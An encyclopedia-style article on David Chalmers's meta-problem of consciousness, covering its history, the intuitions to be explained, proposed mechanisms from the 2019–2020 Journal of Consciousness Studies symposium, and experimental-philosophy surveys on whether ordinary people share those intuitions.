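# Chalmers's meta-problem of consciousness and the 2019–2020 symposium

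## How Chalmers posed the meta-problem, 1990 to 2018

The meta-problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why people think consciousness is hard to explain. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers named it in 2018, more than twenty years after he named the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. The meta-problem concerns people's judgments, which psychology and neuroscience can study with their usual methods. Philosophers disagree about whether solving the meta-problem would also reveal anything about consciousness itself.

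"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A mental state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Seeing a bright red square and feeling a pain are standard examples. A standard example of a nonconscious state is a person's belief that Paris is in France while they are thinking about something else.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) contrasts the hard problem with what he calls the easy problems, which are to explain functions such as learning, memory, perceptual integration and verbal report. These are easy only in that researchers know what a solution would look like, namely a neural or computational mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is to explain why this processing comes with any experience at all, a question that seems to remain even after all the mechanisms are known.

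Talk about consciousness is one of the functions on the easy side. People say that they cannot see how consciousness could be physical, or that explaining behaviour leaves experience out. Chalmers calls such remarks problem reports. They are human behaviour, so anyone who thinks all human behaviour has a physical explanation should think these reports have one too. The meta-problem is therefore, strictly speaking, an easy problem, though it is unusually closely tied to the hard problem.

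Three positions recur throughout the debate. Realism here is the view that phenomenal consciousness exists. Strong illusionism is the view that it only seems to exist. Weak illusionism is the view that it exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being non-physical or impossible to put into words. Chalmers thinks some form of weak illusionism is almost certainly true, because people take their visual experience to be detailed right out to the edges, and it isn't. He doubts that this helps with the hard problem, which arises as long as there is something it is like to be us. He is a realist and holds that consciousness does not reduce to anything physical. He adds that if he thought the mind was wholly physical, as materialists do, he would be an illusionist.

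### Earlier versions of the question

Materialists had long tried to weaken dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, by explaining why people find it tempting. Chalmers traces the strategy back to Hobbes, Hume, Spinoza and Kant. In 1956 the philosopher U.T. Place blamed a "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that when people describe how things look to them, they are describing real objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. In 1968 David Armstrong compared dualism's appeal to a stage trick in which a sheet covers a woman's head and the audience, seeing no head, thinks it sees a headless woman. In the same way, Armstrong thought, people don't notice that consciousness is a brain process, and so think they notice that it is not one. Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful to the user although the computer contains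 no little folders.

All three men took the judgments they were explaining to be mistaken. Chalmers, by contrast, took consciousness to be real and wondered how talk about it fitted in. In 1987 he argued that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and would be puzzled about it. In 1990 he wrote *Consciousness and Cognition*. On his website's list of *papers on consciousness*, he describes it as a graduate student's paper on the meta-problem "without using that expression" and says that he never tried to publish it. The paper's central puzzle is that our claims about consciousness should have a reductive explanation even if consciousness itself has none.

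That paper contains a test for theories, which Chalmers quotes again in 2018. A completed theory of mind must explain why we are conscious, explain why we claim and think that we are, and make the two explanations cohere. A theory that put consciousness in one brain process and traced all talk of consciousness to another, unconnected process would meet the first two requirements but fail the third.

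The immediate forerunner of the meta-problem was Keith Frankish's "illusion problem" of 2016, the problem of explaining how the illusion of consciousness arises. Frankish had been calling it the magic problem, and Chalmers suggested the new name. The illusion problem assumes that consciousness is an illusion, which few theorists accept. Chalmers wanted a version that everyone could work on before drawing their own conclusions. Adding the assumption back gives the illusion problem as a special case. Realists also have a reason to care about the general version, because the mechanism that produces our reports about consciousness is presumably closely connected to consciousness, either because consciousness helps to drive it or because consciousness depends on it.

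Two similar names refer to different questions. Andy Clark's "meta-hard problem" is the question of whether there is a hard problem at all. François Kammerer's "illusion meta-problem" is the question of why people find illusionism so hard to accept, and Chalmers renames it the resistance problem to avoid confusion.

### What needs explaining

Verbal reports are the most objective data, but Chalmers wants to explain the underlying disposition to make such reports and judgments, which he calls a problem intuition. The term covers conclusions that people reach by philosophical argument, though he cares most about the judgments they make before any argument. "I am in pain" does not count, since it reports an experience without suggesting that having one is odd.

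He treats the first four kinds in this table as central and the other five as closely related, and he does not claim the list is complete.

| Kind of intuition | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanatory | A full account of what the brain does would still not explain experience. |
| Metaphysical | Consciousness is not physical. |
| Knowledge | Someone who has never seen colours cannot learn from brain science what seeing red is like. |
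| Modal | There could be an exact physical copy of a person with no experience at all. |
| Value | Life is worth living because we are conscious. |
| Distribution | Robots are not conscious. |
| Self | There is a subject to whom all my experiences belong. |
| Quality | The red of a tomato, as I see it, is a special, simple quality. |
| Presentation | That red is directly present to me, with nothing in between. |

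The explanatory and metaphysical kinds matter most to Chalmers. The knowledge example comes from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room and knows all the physical facts about colour vision, but seems to learn something when she leaves. Knowledge intuitions also include the thought that nobody can know what it is like to be a bat. Philosophers call the physical copy without experience a zombie, and a milder modal intuition is that your green might be my red. Chalmers left open the empirical question of how many people share these intuitions, but assumed that they have a widely shared basis.

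### Explaining the intuitions without mentioning consciousness

Chalmers asks for a topic-neutral explanation of why people judge that consciousness is puzzling, one that does not refer to consciousness or related notions such as awareness, subjectivity or qualia (the felt qualities of experience). Without this restriction, one could answer that people make the judgment because consciousness *is* puzzling and they notice. That may be true, but explaining the judgment would then require explaining consciousness, which would turn the easy problem back into the hard one, and no illusionist could accept the answer.

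This still allows many sorts of explanation. A physical or computational explanation describes the mechanisms that generate the reports. A representational one attributes them to an internal model that represents the person as having certain properties. Rational explanations show why it would make sense for a system to judge as it does, and historical ones describe how systems with such dispositions arose and what use, if any, the dispositions had. A structural explanation describes a pattern of causes and effects without specifying what fills each role.

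A structural explanation of behaviour can be topic-neutral even if consciousness has effects. Suppose, as some dualists do, that a non-physical consciousness affects the brain by collapsing quantum wave functions, and suppose that it always does so with the standard probabilities. One could then explain human behaviour by saying that *something* collapses the wave function in those circumstances, without saying that it is consciousness. The explanation would be good but incomplete. Chalmers draws a comparison with neurons. A computational explanation of what a person does need not mention neurons, and nobody infers from this that neurons do nothing. Consciousness might likewise carry out the processes that the topic-neutral explanation describes. Chalmers calls this view realizationism and thinks it is the most promising one for a realist.

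The requirement forces him to narrow what he is explaining. Problem intuitions are about consciousness, and Chalmers, like some others, thinks that a belief about consciousness depends partly on consciousness itself, so no topic-neutral account could explain it in full. He instead tries to explain judgments that don't mention consciousness, such as "We have special properties that are hard to explain", or "We have first-person knowledge of X, and X is hard to explain physically". He calls these quasi-phenomenal judgments, and even a zombie might make them.

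Katalin Balog thinks that Chalmers concedes too much here. In *Disillusioned* (2020), she defends type-B materialism. On this view, experiences are physical processes, but we think of them through phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use when we attend to an experience from the inside. These are so isolated from our physical concepts that no physical description seems to explain an experience. Balog explains the intuitions by appealing to the felt character of experience. She holds that a thought about a present experience contains that experience, which is why the experience seems so directly present. She argues that the project favours illusionism because topic-neutrality excludes her explanation as it stands but excludes nothing an illusionist needs.

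Balog also argues that the trimmed judgments cannot be explained in the trimmed vocabulary. Someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones, which they loathe, might see a red one and think, "I don't want this carnation in my house." The thought leaves out colour, but an explanation of it has to include colour, since a pink carnation would not have provoked it. In the same way, an explanation of puzzlement about consciousness must not imply puzzlement in cases where people feel none. People are much less puzzled when they introspect their beliefs, for example. Chalmers attributes the difference to a sense of acquaintance, the sense that our experiences are directly given to us and show us their full nature. Balog replies that no functional vocabulary captures acquaintance. She also describes imaginary yogis with special concepts that pick out their own brain states as directly as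 phenomenal concepts pick out experiences, though these brain states are not experiences. She says the yogis' concepts have almost the same functional profile as ours, yet the yogis would arguably find nothing puzzling.

The 2018 article had already partly allowed for such a view. Chalmers widens the meta-problem so that it can be solved either by explaining the intuitions in topic-neutral terms or by explaining why nobody can. He calls the claim that nobody can "meta-problem nihilism". He also lets realists relax the topic-neutrality requirement when they build their own theories. But unlike the nihilists he has in mind, Balog does not think that human behaviour resists systematic explanation. She accepts that a physical account could in principle explain the intuitions, or at least the brain states that go with them. She objects that such an account would change the subject, because it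 would explain neural processes and not judgments in the everyday terms that make them relevant to the hard problem.

The yogis are the weak point in Balog's case. Problem intuitions are dispositions to judge and report. If the yogis feel no puzzlement where other people do, their dispositions differ, and a physicalist should expect an underlying physical difference. Balog's description suggests one. Her yogis admit they have no idea what the states they pick out are like in themselves, whereas people who introspect a pain tend to think its nature is plain to them. One can state that contrast without assuming that anybody is conscious. Still, she has found where Chalmers's account is unfinished, since he says the sense of acquaintance still needs an explanation.

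### The meta-problem challenge

In 2018, Chalmers recast his 1990 coherence test as a challenge to every theory on which consciousness is real. Suppose a theory names some mechanism M as the basis of consciousness. Realists think our judgments about consciousness reflect what consciousness is like, so it would be very strange if M had little or nothing to do with producing those judgments. The theory must therefore explain how M plays a central part in producing them. M need not produce them alone, because introspection presumably involves other processes too. Since Chalmers frames the demand in terms of mechanisms, it applies equally to theorists who think consciousness is something over and above M.

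His main example is integrated information theory, associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. It identifies the basis of consciousness with integrated information, roughly the degree to which a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts, measured by a quantity called phi. According to the theory, for any system with high phi there could be a simulation that runs the same computation with a phi of zero. The simulation would behave exactly like the original and make the same reports, including the report that consciousness is hard to explain. A single computational explanation therefore seems to cover the reports of both systems, and that explanation does not need integrated information. It is also unclear why a system with high phi should be any more likely to make such reports than one with middling phi.

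Chalmers does not regard this as a refutation. A defender could say that integrated information is not necessary for the reports but does cause them in the systems that have it. Biological theories, which deny consciousness to silicon copies of us, face the same difficulty and can make the same reply. It may work better for them, since it is far from obvious how a high value of phi could cause any report.

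Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain. The theory starts from a better position, because people can plausibly report only what is widely available, but it does not yet explain why they report that experience is puzzling.

The challenge also applies to theories that make consciousness look too easy to explain. Analytic functionalists such as Armstrong hold that the concept of pain is the concept of a state with a certain causal role. Thomas Nagel objected in 1970 that this leaves unexplained why anyone ever worried about other minds, since nobody worries about whether other people have states with the right causal roles. Chalmers extends the point by arguing that if our concepts of experience were functional, the hard problem would seem like one more easy problem, which it does not. This seems the most effective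 use of the challenge, because it relies only on the fact that people find consciousness puzzling and assumes nothing about what consciousness is.

Others have doubted how much the challenge can show. In *Two Caveats to the Meta-Problem Challenge*, Kirkeby-Hinrup (2020) points out that M might be neutral about the content it makes conscious, much as a projector lamp makes any slide visible without affecting the picture. M would then have no systematic connection to what we are conscious of, and a correct theory could fail the test. This caveat is strongest against the demand that M explain why people find consciousness *puzzling*. A neutral mechanism might still explain why people can report their experiences, which is roughly as much as the workspace theory explains. Kirkeby-Hinrup's other caveat is that problem intuitions deserve no special status in explaining anything about the hard problem.

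White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues against the hope that solving the meta-problem will shed light on the hard problem. Dualists and other non-reductive realists think that consciousness exists and is not identical with any physical event or function, and they can say that non-physical experiences help to cause problem reports. Reductive realists think that consciousness exists and is physical, and they can say that the reports are caused by brain states which really are experiences, but which people misdescribe. Eliminativists think that consciousness does not exist, and they can say that the brain merely has a misleading model of itself. To find out which explanation fits a given speaker, one would first have to know whether the speaker's brain states are experiences, come with experiences, or neither. That is the hard problem again, so the three camps are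 left in a stalemate.

Chalmers had tried to narrow the range of candidate solutions by arguing that weak illusionism leaves the hard problem unsolved. White answers that weak illusionism might still correctly explain why people make problem reports, and that rejecting it because it doesn't help with the hard problem assumes that the right solution to the meta-problem will help.

White's argument succeeds against anyone who expects the meta-problem to eliminate one of the three camps, the dualists, reductive realists or eliminativists. White counts only such an elimination as significant light, but grants that Chalmers may have meant something weaker. Chalmers did allow that a solution might merely limit the form that an answer to the hard problem can take, and White agrees that the meta-problem may rule out particular reductive theories. So findings about what produces the reports could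 favour one account of the mechanism over another, even if all three camps kept their positions.

### The symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the article in its September/October 2018 issue and then invited replies from philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists. Its call for papers, *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, set a limit of 4,000 words and a deadline of 31 January 2019. Kammerer, who formulated the illusion meta-problem, was the guest editor. The journal printed 39 commentaries in two double issues: volume 26, numbers 9–10 (2019), and volume 27, numbers 5–6 (2020).

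Chalmers answered in three articles in the second of these. In the first, *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (2020), he sorted the commentaries into three rough groups, in a passage quoted on Closer to Truth's web page *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. About half discuss possible solutions. About a quarter ask whether intuitions about consciousness are universal, widespread or local to particular cultures. He addressed that question in his second article, *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* The remaining quarter or so concern illusionism, especially the argument that explaining our belief in consciousness would undermine that belief. He took up that argument in the third, *Debunking Arguments for Illusionism about Consciousness*.

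## Explanations of why consciousness seems hard to explain

The 2018 article goes through about fifteen ways of explaining the problem intuitions without mentioning consciousness. Chalmers favours seven and thinks they work best together. He often approaches the problem as an engineer would, asking what a robot would need to perceive, act and communicate, and whether the same equipment would leave it puzzled about itself.

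### A robot that sees a red square

Chalmers expects any intelligent system to have an introspective model, which represents its own perceptions, judgments and goals. A robot looking at a red square, for example, has an internal state that represents the square, and it will do better if it can also keep track of that state. In poor light, it may need to register that it is representing a red square without assuming that there is one.

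Such a model doesn't by itself make anything seem mysterious. Chalmers shows this by comparing experiences with beliefs, which people also introspect, and he repeats the comparison at nearly every step. Someone who notices that they believe Canberra is in Australia is using a model of their own mind, but the belief doesn't strike them as something brain science could never explain. Some people report a special experience of thinking, but this is less common and less striking than puzzlement about pain or colour. A good explanation must therefore pass the belief test, which means it must apply to experiences without applying equally to beliefs.

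The robot's concepts of its own states will also have few logical links to its concepts of circuits and voltages. Thomas Nagel suggested in 1974 that a similar separation explains why zombies seem possible. We imagine a brain by picturing how it would look and an experience by putting ourselves in someone's place, and we can do either without the other. But our concept of belief is just as separate from our physical concepts, so this explanation fails the belief test. Chalmers also finds most existing accounts of phenomenal concepts too thin to explain our puzzlement. If the robot merely thinks of "this state", it has no view about the state's nature and so no reason to be puzzled. Being able to recognise the state when it recurs doesn't help either, since people recognise a type of cactus without finding it mysterious.

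Introspective opacity is the fact that introspection does not reveal the physical mechanisms behind mental states. Armstrong relied on it in his comparison with the headless woman illusion. Chalmers objects that failing to notice something rarely makes people think they notice its absence. When one person's head hides another's, nobody sees a headless body, and a user who has no idea how a computer works doesn't think its processes are non-physical. When we introspect our beliefs, they don't seem physical, but they also don't seem non-physical in the way experiences do.

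If someone asks the robot why it thinks there is a red square, it can answer that it is representing one. If they ask why it thinks it is representing one, it can give no further reason, because the mechanism is opaque to it. It will therefore naturally treat its own state as something it knows immediately. This idea was central to the solution Chalmers proposed in the 1990s, but it applies to beliefs too, since people usually know what they believe without inferring it. Andy Clark had suggested that experiences differ because we also know which sense they involve, such as sight or smell. Chalmers answers that we equally know whether we believe something or desire it, and he can't see why knowing the sense should make a state seem to have a felt quality if knowing this doesn't.

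A more promising idea, which Chalmers credits to Derk Pereboom and others, comes from colour vision. The robot's visual system needs to record which objects look alike, but it has little information about the physics of surfaces. An efficient design would place every object on a red–green scale, a blue–yellow scale and a brightness scale, and treat its position as a simple quality. These scales are independent of those the robot uses for size and location, so redness will seem to the robot to be something over and above the physical, even if no object has such a quality. Chalmers thinks this plausibly helps explain why colours seem irreducible to us, and that introspection might attribute simple qualities to mental states for the same reason.

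One possible answer to the belief test is that a belief relates a person to a complex content, such as the cat's being on the mat, so representing it requires no new scale of qualities. However, most philosophers now deny that experiences seem to be simple inner qualities. Seeing red seems to be awareness *of* red, and the robot's visual system already represents red as a quality of the square, so it is unclear why introspection would need another set of qualities.

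Chalmers therefore suggests that introspection introduces a simple relation. The robot's causal connection to the square is complicated, and the robot doesn't need to represent most of it. Its model may just represent the robot as "aware" of red. The robot then takes itself to stand in a simple relation to a simple quality, although both are physically complex. One could model believing as a simple relation too, so the belief test applies again. Chalmers prefers to answer it by appealing to the sense of acquaintance, which extends to both the redness and our awareness of it but arguably not to what we believe.

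He divides this sense into two parts. Presentation is the sense that an experience is immediately before us, which helps explain why we are so certain of having it. Revelation is the sense that introspection shows us an experience's full nature. Revelation would supply what Armstrong's explanation lacks. A robot that knows nothing about its hardware has no reason to deny that its states are physical. If it also assumes that introspection shows it everything about those states, it will conclude that they involve no hardware.

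Chalmers explains neither part, and he says his account is in some respects closer to a detailed description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. This is a large concession, because he relies on acquaintance to pass the belief test. In a passage from his 2020 reply to the commentaries, quoted by Closer to Truth, he again listed the other seven ideas as the elements he had favoured: introspective models, phenomenal concepts, independent roles for those concepts, opacity, immediate knowledge, primitive qualities and primitive relations.

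### Why people reject illusionism about experience

The comparison with colour fails in one respect, because people accept fairly easily that objects lack the simple redness they appear to have, but hardly anyone accepts that their *experience* of red doesn't exist. If introspection attributes simple qualities in the same way that vision does, the two claims should be about equally easy to believe. The resistance problem is to explain why they aren't. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) describes illusionism as a view that most people find absurd and almost impossible to consider seriously, and thinks its defenders should be able to explain why. Elsewhere Kammerer argues that two of the most promising illusionist theories, those of Pereboom and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, don't explain it.

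Kammerer's own explanation is that the way people understand illusions makes an illusion of experience seem impossible. They think of an illusion of water, say, as a state that affects them just as seeing water would, though there is no water. But correctly perceiving an experience involves having one, so on this understanding an illusion of experience would have to include an experience. Chalmers agrees that this explains some of the resistance to the idea that experience is an illusion. He points out, though, that people are just as unwilling to accept the statement that they have no conscious experiences, which doesn't use the concept of illusion.

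Pereboom's (2019) commentary, *Russellian Monism, Introspective Inaccuracy, and the Illusion Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, offers two factors, according to its abstract on PhilArchive. First, we have no way of checking whether introspection represents our experiences accurately, and can't easily imagine one. Second, an illusion of consciousness would itself appear to be conscious. An illusionist can reply that this further appearance is an illusion too. That reply may be consistent, but Pereboom thinks nobody can really imagine it. The first factor seems to me the stronger candidate.

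It does not depend on what people mean by "illusion". It also separates experiences from beliefs, since people's behaviour can show that they don't believe what they think they believe.

### Sensor variables

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, looks for the source of the puzzle in how the brain turns sensory input into beliefs. He begins with a difficulty for any creature that internally models its surroundings. Its senses supply only patterns of stimulation, and one pattern can have several causes. A snake in the grass and an oddly shaped stick may stimulate the eye in the same way.

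If the creature always assumed the most common cause, it would often be wrong. Suppose it left a snake-like stick in the grass and has come back to check that the stick is still there. When it receives the ambiguous pattern, it should conclude that it is seeing the stick. The effect of a stimulus on its beliefs should therefore depend on what it already believes.

According to Schwarz, the standard solution in artificial intelligence is to add sensor variables to the model, whose ordinary variables represent things like the distance to the next tree. A stimulus sets the sensor variables to a particular value regardless of what the rest of the model contains. Adjustable probabilities connect that value to the ordinary variables, so the same value can lead the creature to infer a stick on one occasion and a snake on another.

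The brain would also need to compress its input. Schwarz imagines an eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light. Such an eye could register ten to the power of one million patterns, too many for the brain to store a separate response to each. He suggests that the brain first extracts edges, shapes, colours and movements, and that the sensor variables register the result. The brain may then reuse the same colour scales to describe external objects.

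The stimulus makes the creature certain of the values of its sensor variables, but the creature doesn't learn from it what is physically happening. For example, the stimulus may involve neurons releasing glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between them, but a creature unsure whether this is happening won't find out by receiving the stimulus. In its model, every physical hypothesis is compatible with every value of the sensor variables. If the creature learned to talk and to theorise about perception, Schwarz would expect it to say that experience directly reveals special facts that the physical facts don't determine. It could then wonder whether others see green as it does, or whether a physical copy of it might feel nothing.

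This account passes the belief test, because sensor variables register sensory input and beliefs are not sensory input. It also improves on plain opacity by giving the creature something positive to be certain of. The final step is the least secure, because things can be logically independent without seeming non-physical, as the distance to a tree and the slope of the ground are. Schwarz needs certainty combined with independence from *everything* else in the creature's model to produce the judgment that experience is special, and only a worked-out model of such a creature could show that it would.

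Schwarz concludes that the special properties are an illusion, but he doesn't conclude that nobody feels pain. He imagines a wholly physical man, Bob, whose language has a sentence that people say when a burn sets their sensor variables in a certain way. When Bob burns his fingers and says it, he follows the rules of his language, so it is natural to call the sentence true, although in a strict sense it may be neither true nor false because it does not describe the physical world. In a blog post also titled *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz adds that a person who gave no credence to any such statement would have a broken system for updating beliefs. That suggests an answer to the resistance problem, namely that people can't stop treating experiences as real without disabling the process by which they learn from their senses.

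### Mid-level inferences

Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, propose a related mechanism. They start from the theory that the brain performs a hierarchy of inferences, from raw stimulation at the bottom to judgments about objects and events at the top. States in between re-code the stimulation in a more useful form. In the robot's case, such a state might represent a red, square shape, which is more than a list of pixel values but less than the judgment that a painted tile is on the floor.

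Clark and colleagues argue that familiar evolutionary pressures may lead a system to represent some of these mid-level inferences as especially certain. The system can also recognise that these inferences don't establish what is in the world, since a white tile under red light could produce the same state as a red tile under white light. It thus comes to distinguish its experience from the world, because it is sure only of its experience. A more advanced system then represents the mid-level states as irreducibly special and becomes increasingly puzzled by them.

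The belief that Canberra is in Australia lies higher in such a hierarchy and concerns the world directly, so this mechanism can also distinguish experiences from beliefs. The explanation depends on people being certain of a state that seems to concern the world but does not settle what the world is like. Certainty alone would not be enough, because people are certain that two and two make four without finding arithmetic ineffable.

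Schwarz's theory has much the same structure, but he denies that the special properties exist. *Bayesing Qualia*, by contrast, calls its account realist because it "identifies qualia with distinctive mid-level sensory states". Accepting this kind of mechanism therefore leaves open whether to call its product an illusion.

### Attention, evidence and primitive concepts

Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain models its own attention in simplified form, and that this model produces our claims to be aware. In his commentary, *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) argues that a machine with such a model could not discover by introspection that its claims rested on computation. The theory resembles Chalmers's idea of a primitive relation. Chalmers objects that Graziano's 2013 book doesn't really explain why the model should represent awareness as ethereal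 or non-physical. He also doubts that the brain is modelling attention, since people ordinarily think they are aware of things they aren't attending to. He would instead say that consciousness is a simplified model of representation in general.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness and the Evidential Approach*, Kammerer (2019) proposes to explain the intuitions by relating our representations of experiences to the wider processes by which we think about evidence. This is a natural approach to the resistance problem because people treat how things appear to them as their evidence for everything else, so they find it hard to see what could count as evidence against the appearances themselves.

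In *Generating Explanatory Gaps*, Fiala and Nichols (2019) argue that minds with primitive concepts, which have no simpler parts, will tend to find explanatory gaps, and they predict gaps about things other than consciousness too. They find support in other areas of philosophy where some theorists hold that a thing can't be analysed any further. The prediction makes their theory easier to test, but if the gaps are common, something else must explain why the one about consciousness troubles people so much. In *Why Does the Brain-Mind (Consciousness) Problem Seem So Hard?*, Storm (2020) suggests that humans may be born dualists because evolution gave them one brain system for understanding simple physical things and another for understanding minds.

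### Explanations that Chalmers had rated low

Thinking about a pain often involves something like a faint pain, while thinking about neurons does not. Some materialists suggest that people mistake this difference between thoughts for a difference between the things they are thinking about, and so conclude that pain can't be a brain state. Chalmers considered this one of the least promising explanations. He said that philosophers usually avoid such errors easily, and that the explanation predicts too many of them. For example, people readily accept that pain is their brother's least favourite state, although thinking of it under that description needn't hurt.

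In *On Chalmers on the Meta-Problem*, Haoying Liu (2020) defends the explanation by arguing that thinking about consciousness requires a special mode of thought that activates consciousness itself. This encourages the mistaken intuition that a first-person thought about experience and a third-person thought about the brain can't refer to the same thing. Calling the error an intuition rather than a piece of reasoning is less insulting to philosophers, who might keep the intuition even after spotting the fallacy. The brother example remains awkward because it also pairs a thought that involves feeling with one that doesn't. Liu would need to explain why descriptions of the brain provoke the intuition when other descriptions don't.

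David Papineau gave an early version of this explanation in 1993, calling it the "antipathetic fallacy", but has since become open to several others. His *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) is mainly about what needs explaining. Chalmers had long traced the hard problem to the fact that nobody can deduce truths about experience from physical truths by reasoning alone. Papineau is surprised, and pleased, that this doesn't appear on the 2018 list. Many other kinds of fact also seem impossible to deduce from physics but don't cause the same perplexity. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is unique in this respect, so ordinary people are unlikely to be reacting to it.

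Papineau thinks that people start out as dualists. When they ask how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, they already assume there are two things, as when fire gives rise to smoke, whereas nobody says that H<sub>2</sub>O gives rise to water. The question then becomes why dualism is so attractive, which he regards as a matter for empirical research. He also objects to Chalmers's claim that weak illusionism leaves the hard problem unsolved. If the problem consists of intuitions that consciousness is non-physical, a materialist can answer it by saying the intuitions are false and explaining why people have them. If the problem is only that facts about consciousness can't be deduced from physical facts, materialists already accept this and deny that it shows consciousness to be non-physical. Chalmers's formulation in terms of functions escapes part of this criticism, because one can ask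 why a brain process feels like anything without assuming that the feeling is a separate thing.

Others think the difficulty lies in our conception of matter. Physics describes the structure of the physical world in equations, and may leave out its intrinsic nature, which could be closely tied to consciousness. Chalmers agrees that this explains part of the apparent gap between physical processes and experience. But he argues that the central intuition is that explaining functions doesn't explain experience, and that a richer conception of matter doesn't affect this intuition.

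Strawson (2019), in *Underestimating the Physical*, argues that people who think consciousness can't be physical nearly always believe they know more about the physical than they do. He says that nothing in physics or everyday life gives us a good reason to exclude consciousness from the physical. He recommends treating the issue as physicists treat wave–particle duality, with "acceptance without expectation of understanding". McClelland (2020), in *Ignorance and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, also thinks Chalmers dismissed the appeal to ignorance too quickly, and that its plausibility depends on exactly how one states the intuitions. Ignorance of matter might well explain the judgment that consciousness is not physical, but it has more difficulty with the belief test, because we are just as ignorant of the intrinsic nature of whatever underlies our beliefs.

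### Testing an explanation with a computer program

Chalmers suggests testing these proposals by building them into computer models and seeing whether the models produce reports about themselves like those people give. In 2018 he knew of only one attempt, by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris, who built a simple software agent using a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by logical rules. They based the agent's design on principles they attributed to Chalmers's work of the 1990s and to a 2016 paper by Kammerer. The agent produced a few simple reports whose structure resembled, in some respects, what people say about their experiences.

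Chalmers thinks that a model whose reports matched human ones reasonably well would offer a candidate solution to the meta-problem. It would be only a candidate because different mechanisms can produce the same reports. Researchers would need evidence about human brains and judgments to determine which mechanism people use.

Muehlhauser and Shlegeris's program is also relevant to testing whether a machine is conscious. Several researchers have proposed tests based on what machines say about consciousness, including Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's "artificial consciousness test" of 2017. The rough idea is that a machine that behaves as if consciousness puzzles it is probably conscious. The program reproduced some aspects of this behaviour, but it was so simple that most people would deny it was conscious. If more developed models follow the same pattern, Chalmers writes, we should probably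 be cautious about such tests.

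## Do most people have these intuitions?

In 2018, Chalmers assumed that most people share the problem intuitions, or at least whatever gives rise to them. He knew that some people reject all of these intuitions on reflection. But he supposed that what people say about the mind depends partly on things nearly all humans share, such as introspective mechanisms, and partly on things that vary, such as culture, language and theoretical background, which might sometimes overwhelm the shared ones. He thought that even if he was wrong, the intuitions would be worth explaining in the people who have them. Illusionists in particular would need such an explanation to show that the intuitions are illusory.

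Chalmers had little evidence on this question. Psychologists had asked whether people think a self could move between bodies or survive death, and whether they think machines or corporations can feel pain, but hardly anyone had asked about the hard problem. One exception was a 2018 study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo, who asked people whether science could someday fully explain various phenomena. Participants were more doubtful about phenomena that involve subjective experience. However, as Díaz notes in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, critics pointed out that the average answer was still on the optimistic side for the vast majority of items. Participants apparently thought that experience was harder to explain than other things but that science would still explain it. This doesn't settle whether most people see a hard problem, because someone who thinks brain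 mechanisms can't explain experience might still expect a future science to explain it in some other way.

### Robots that see red

The best-known evidence against Chalmers's assumption comes from experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to find out what people think. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery published the original study in 2010, and Sytsma explains the reasoning behind it in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* (2014). Philosophers often say that the existence of phenomenal consciousness is obvious to anyone who has seen red or felt pain. If they are right, ordinary people should class seeing red and feeling pain together, as philosophers do.

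Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes the experiment. Participants read about either a human or a small robot that did not look human. In one story, the human or robot had to pick out a red box from among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door, and did so. In another, the red box gave an electric shock, and the human or robot did not try to move it again. Participants then said whether the human or robot had seen red, or had felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). Their average answers were:

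| Question | Philosophers | Non-philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the human see red? | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Did the human feel pain? | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| Did the robot see red? | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Non-philosophers tended to say that the robot saw red but felt no pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people lack the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, which covers both seeing red and feeling pain because there is something it is like to be in each state. The result itself is fairly secure, since a project that repeated a selection of experimental philosophy studies again found that non-philosophers were more willing than philosophers to say the robot saw red.

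In *No Problem*, written for the symposium, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the experiment in a new cross-cultural study. They argued that people can't be puzzled by the felt side of mental states unless they recognise that there is one. Critics had complained that "seeing" was a poor word for testing this, so Sytsma and Ozdemir added four conditions asking whether the human or robot was "experiencing" red or pain. The answers followed the same pattern. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reports that participants' average ratings for whether the robot experienced red and whether it saw red did not differ significantly.

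In January 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir subtitled their draft "Evidence that Problem Intuitions Are Not Widespread". By May they had changed the subtitle to say that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. The new subtitle is closer to what they tested, but Chalmers only needs the intuitions to be widespread. He said in 2018 that he was neutral on whether ordinary people have a single concept covering all experiences. He thinks many or most people have concepts of particular experiences, such as feeling pain, and that the most common intuitions, such as that your green might be my red, involve only these. According to Reuter, he made a similar reply in 2020, arguing that the meta-problem also arises for pain alone. This is a good reply to the inference that people who lack the general concept also lack the intuitions, because a person can wonder how brain activity could amount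 to pain without having any idea of what pain and seeing red have in common.

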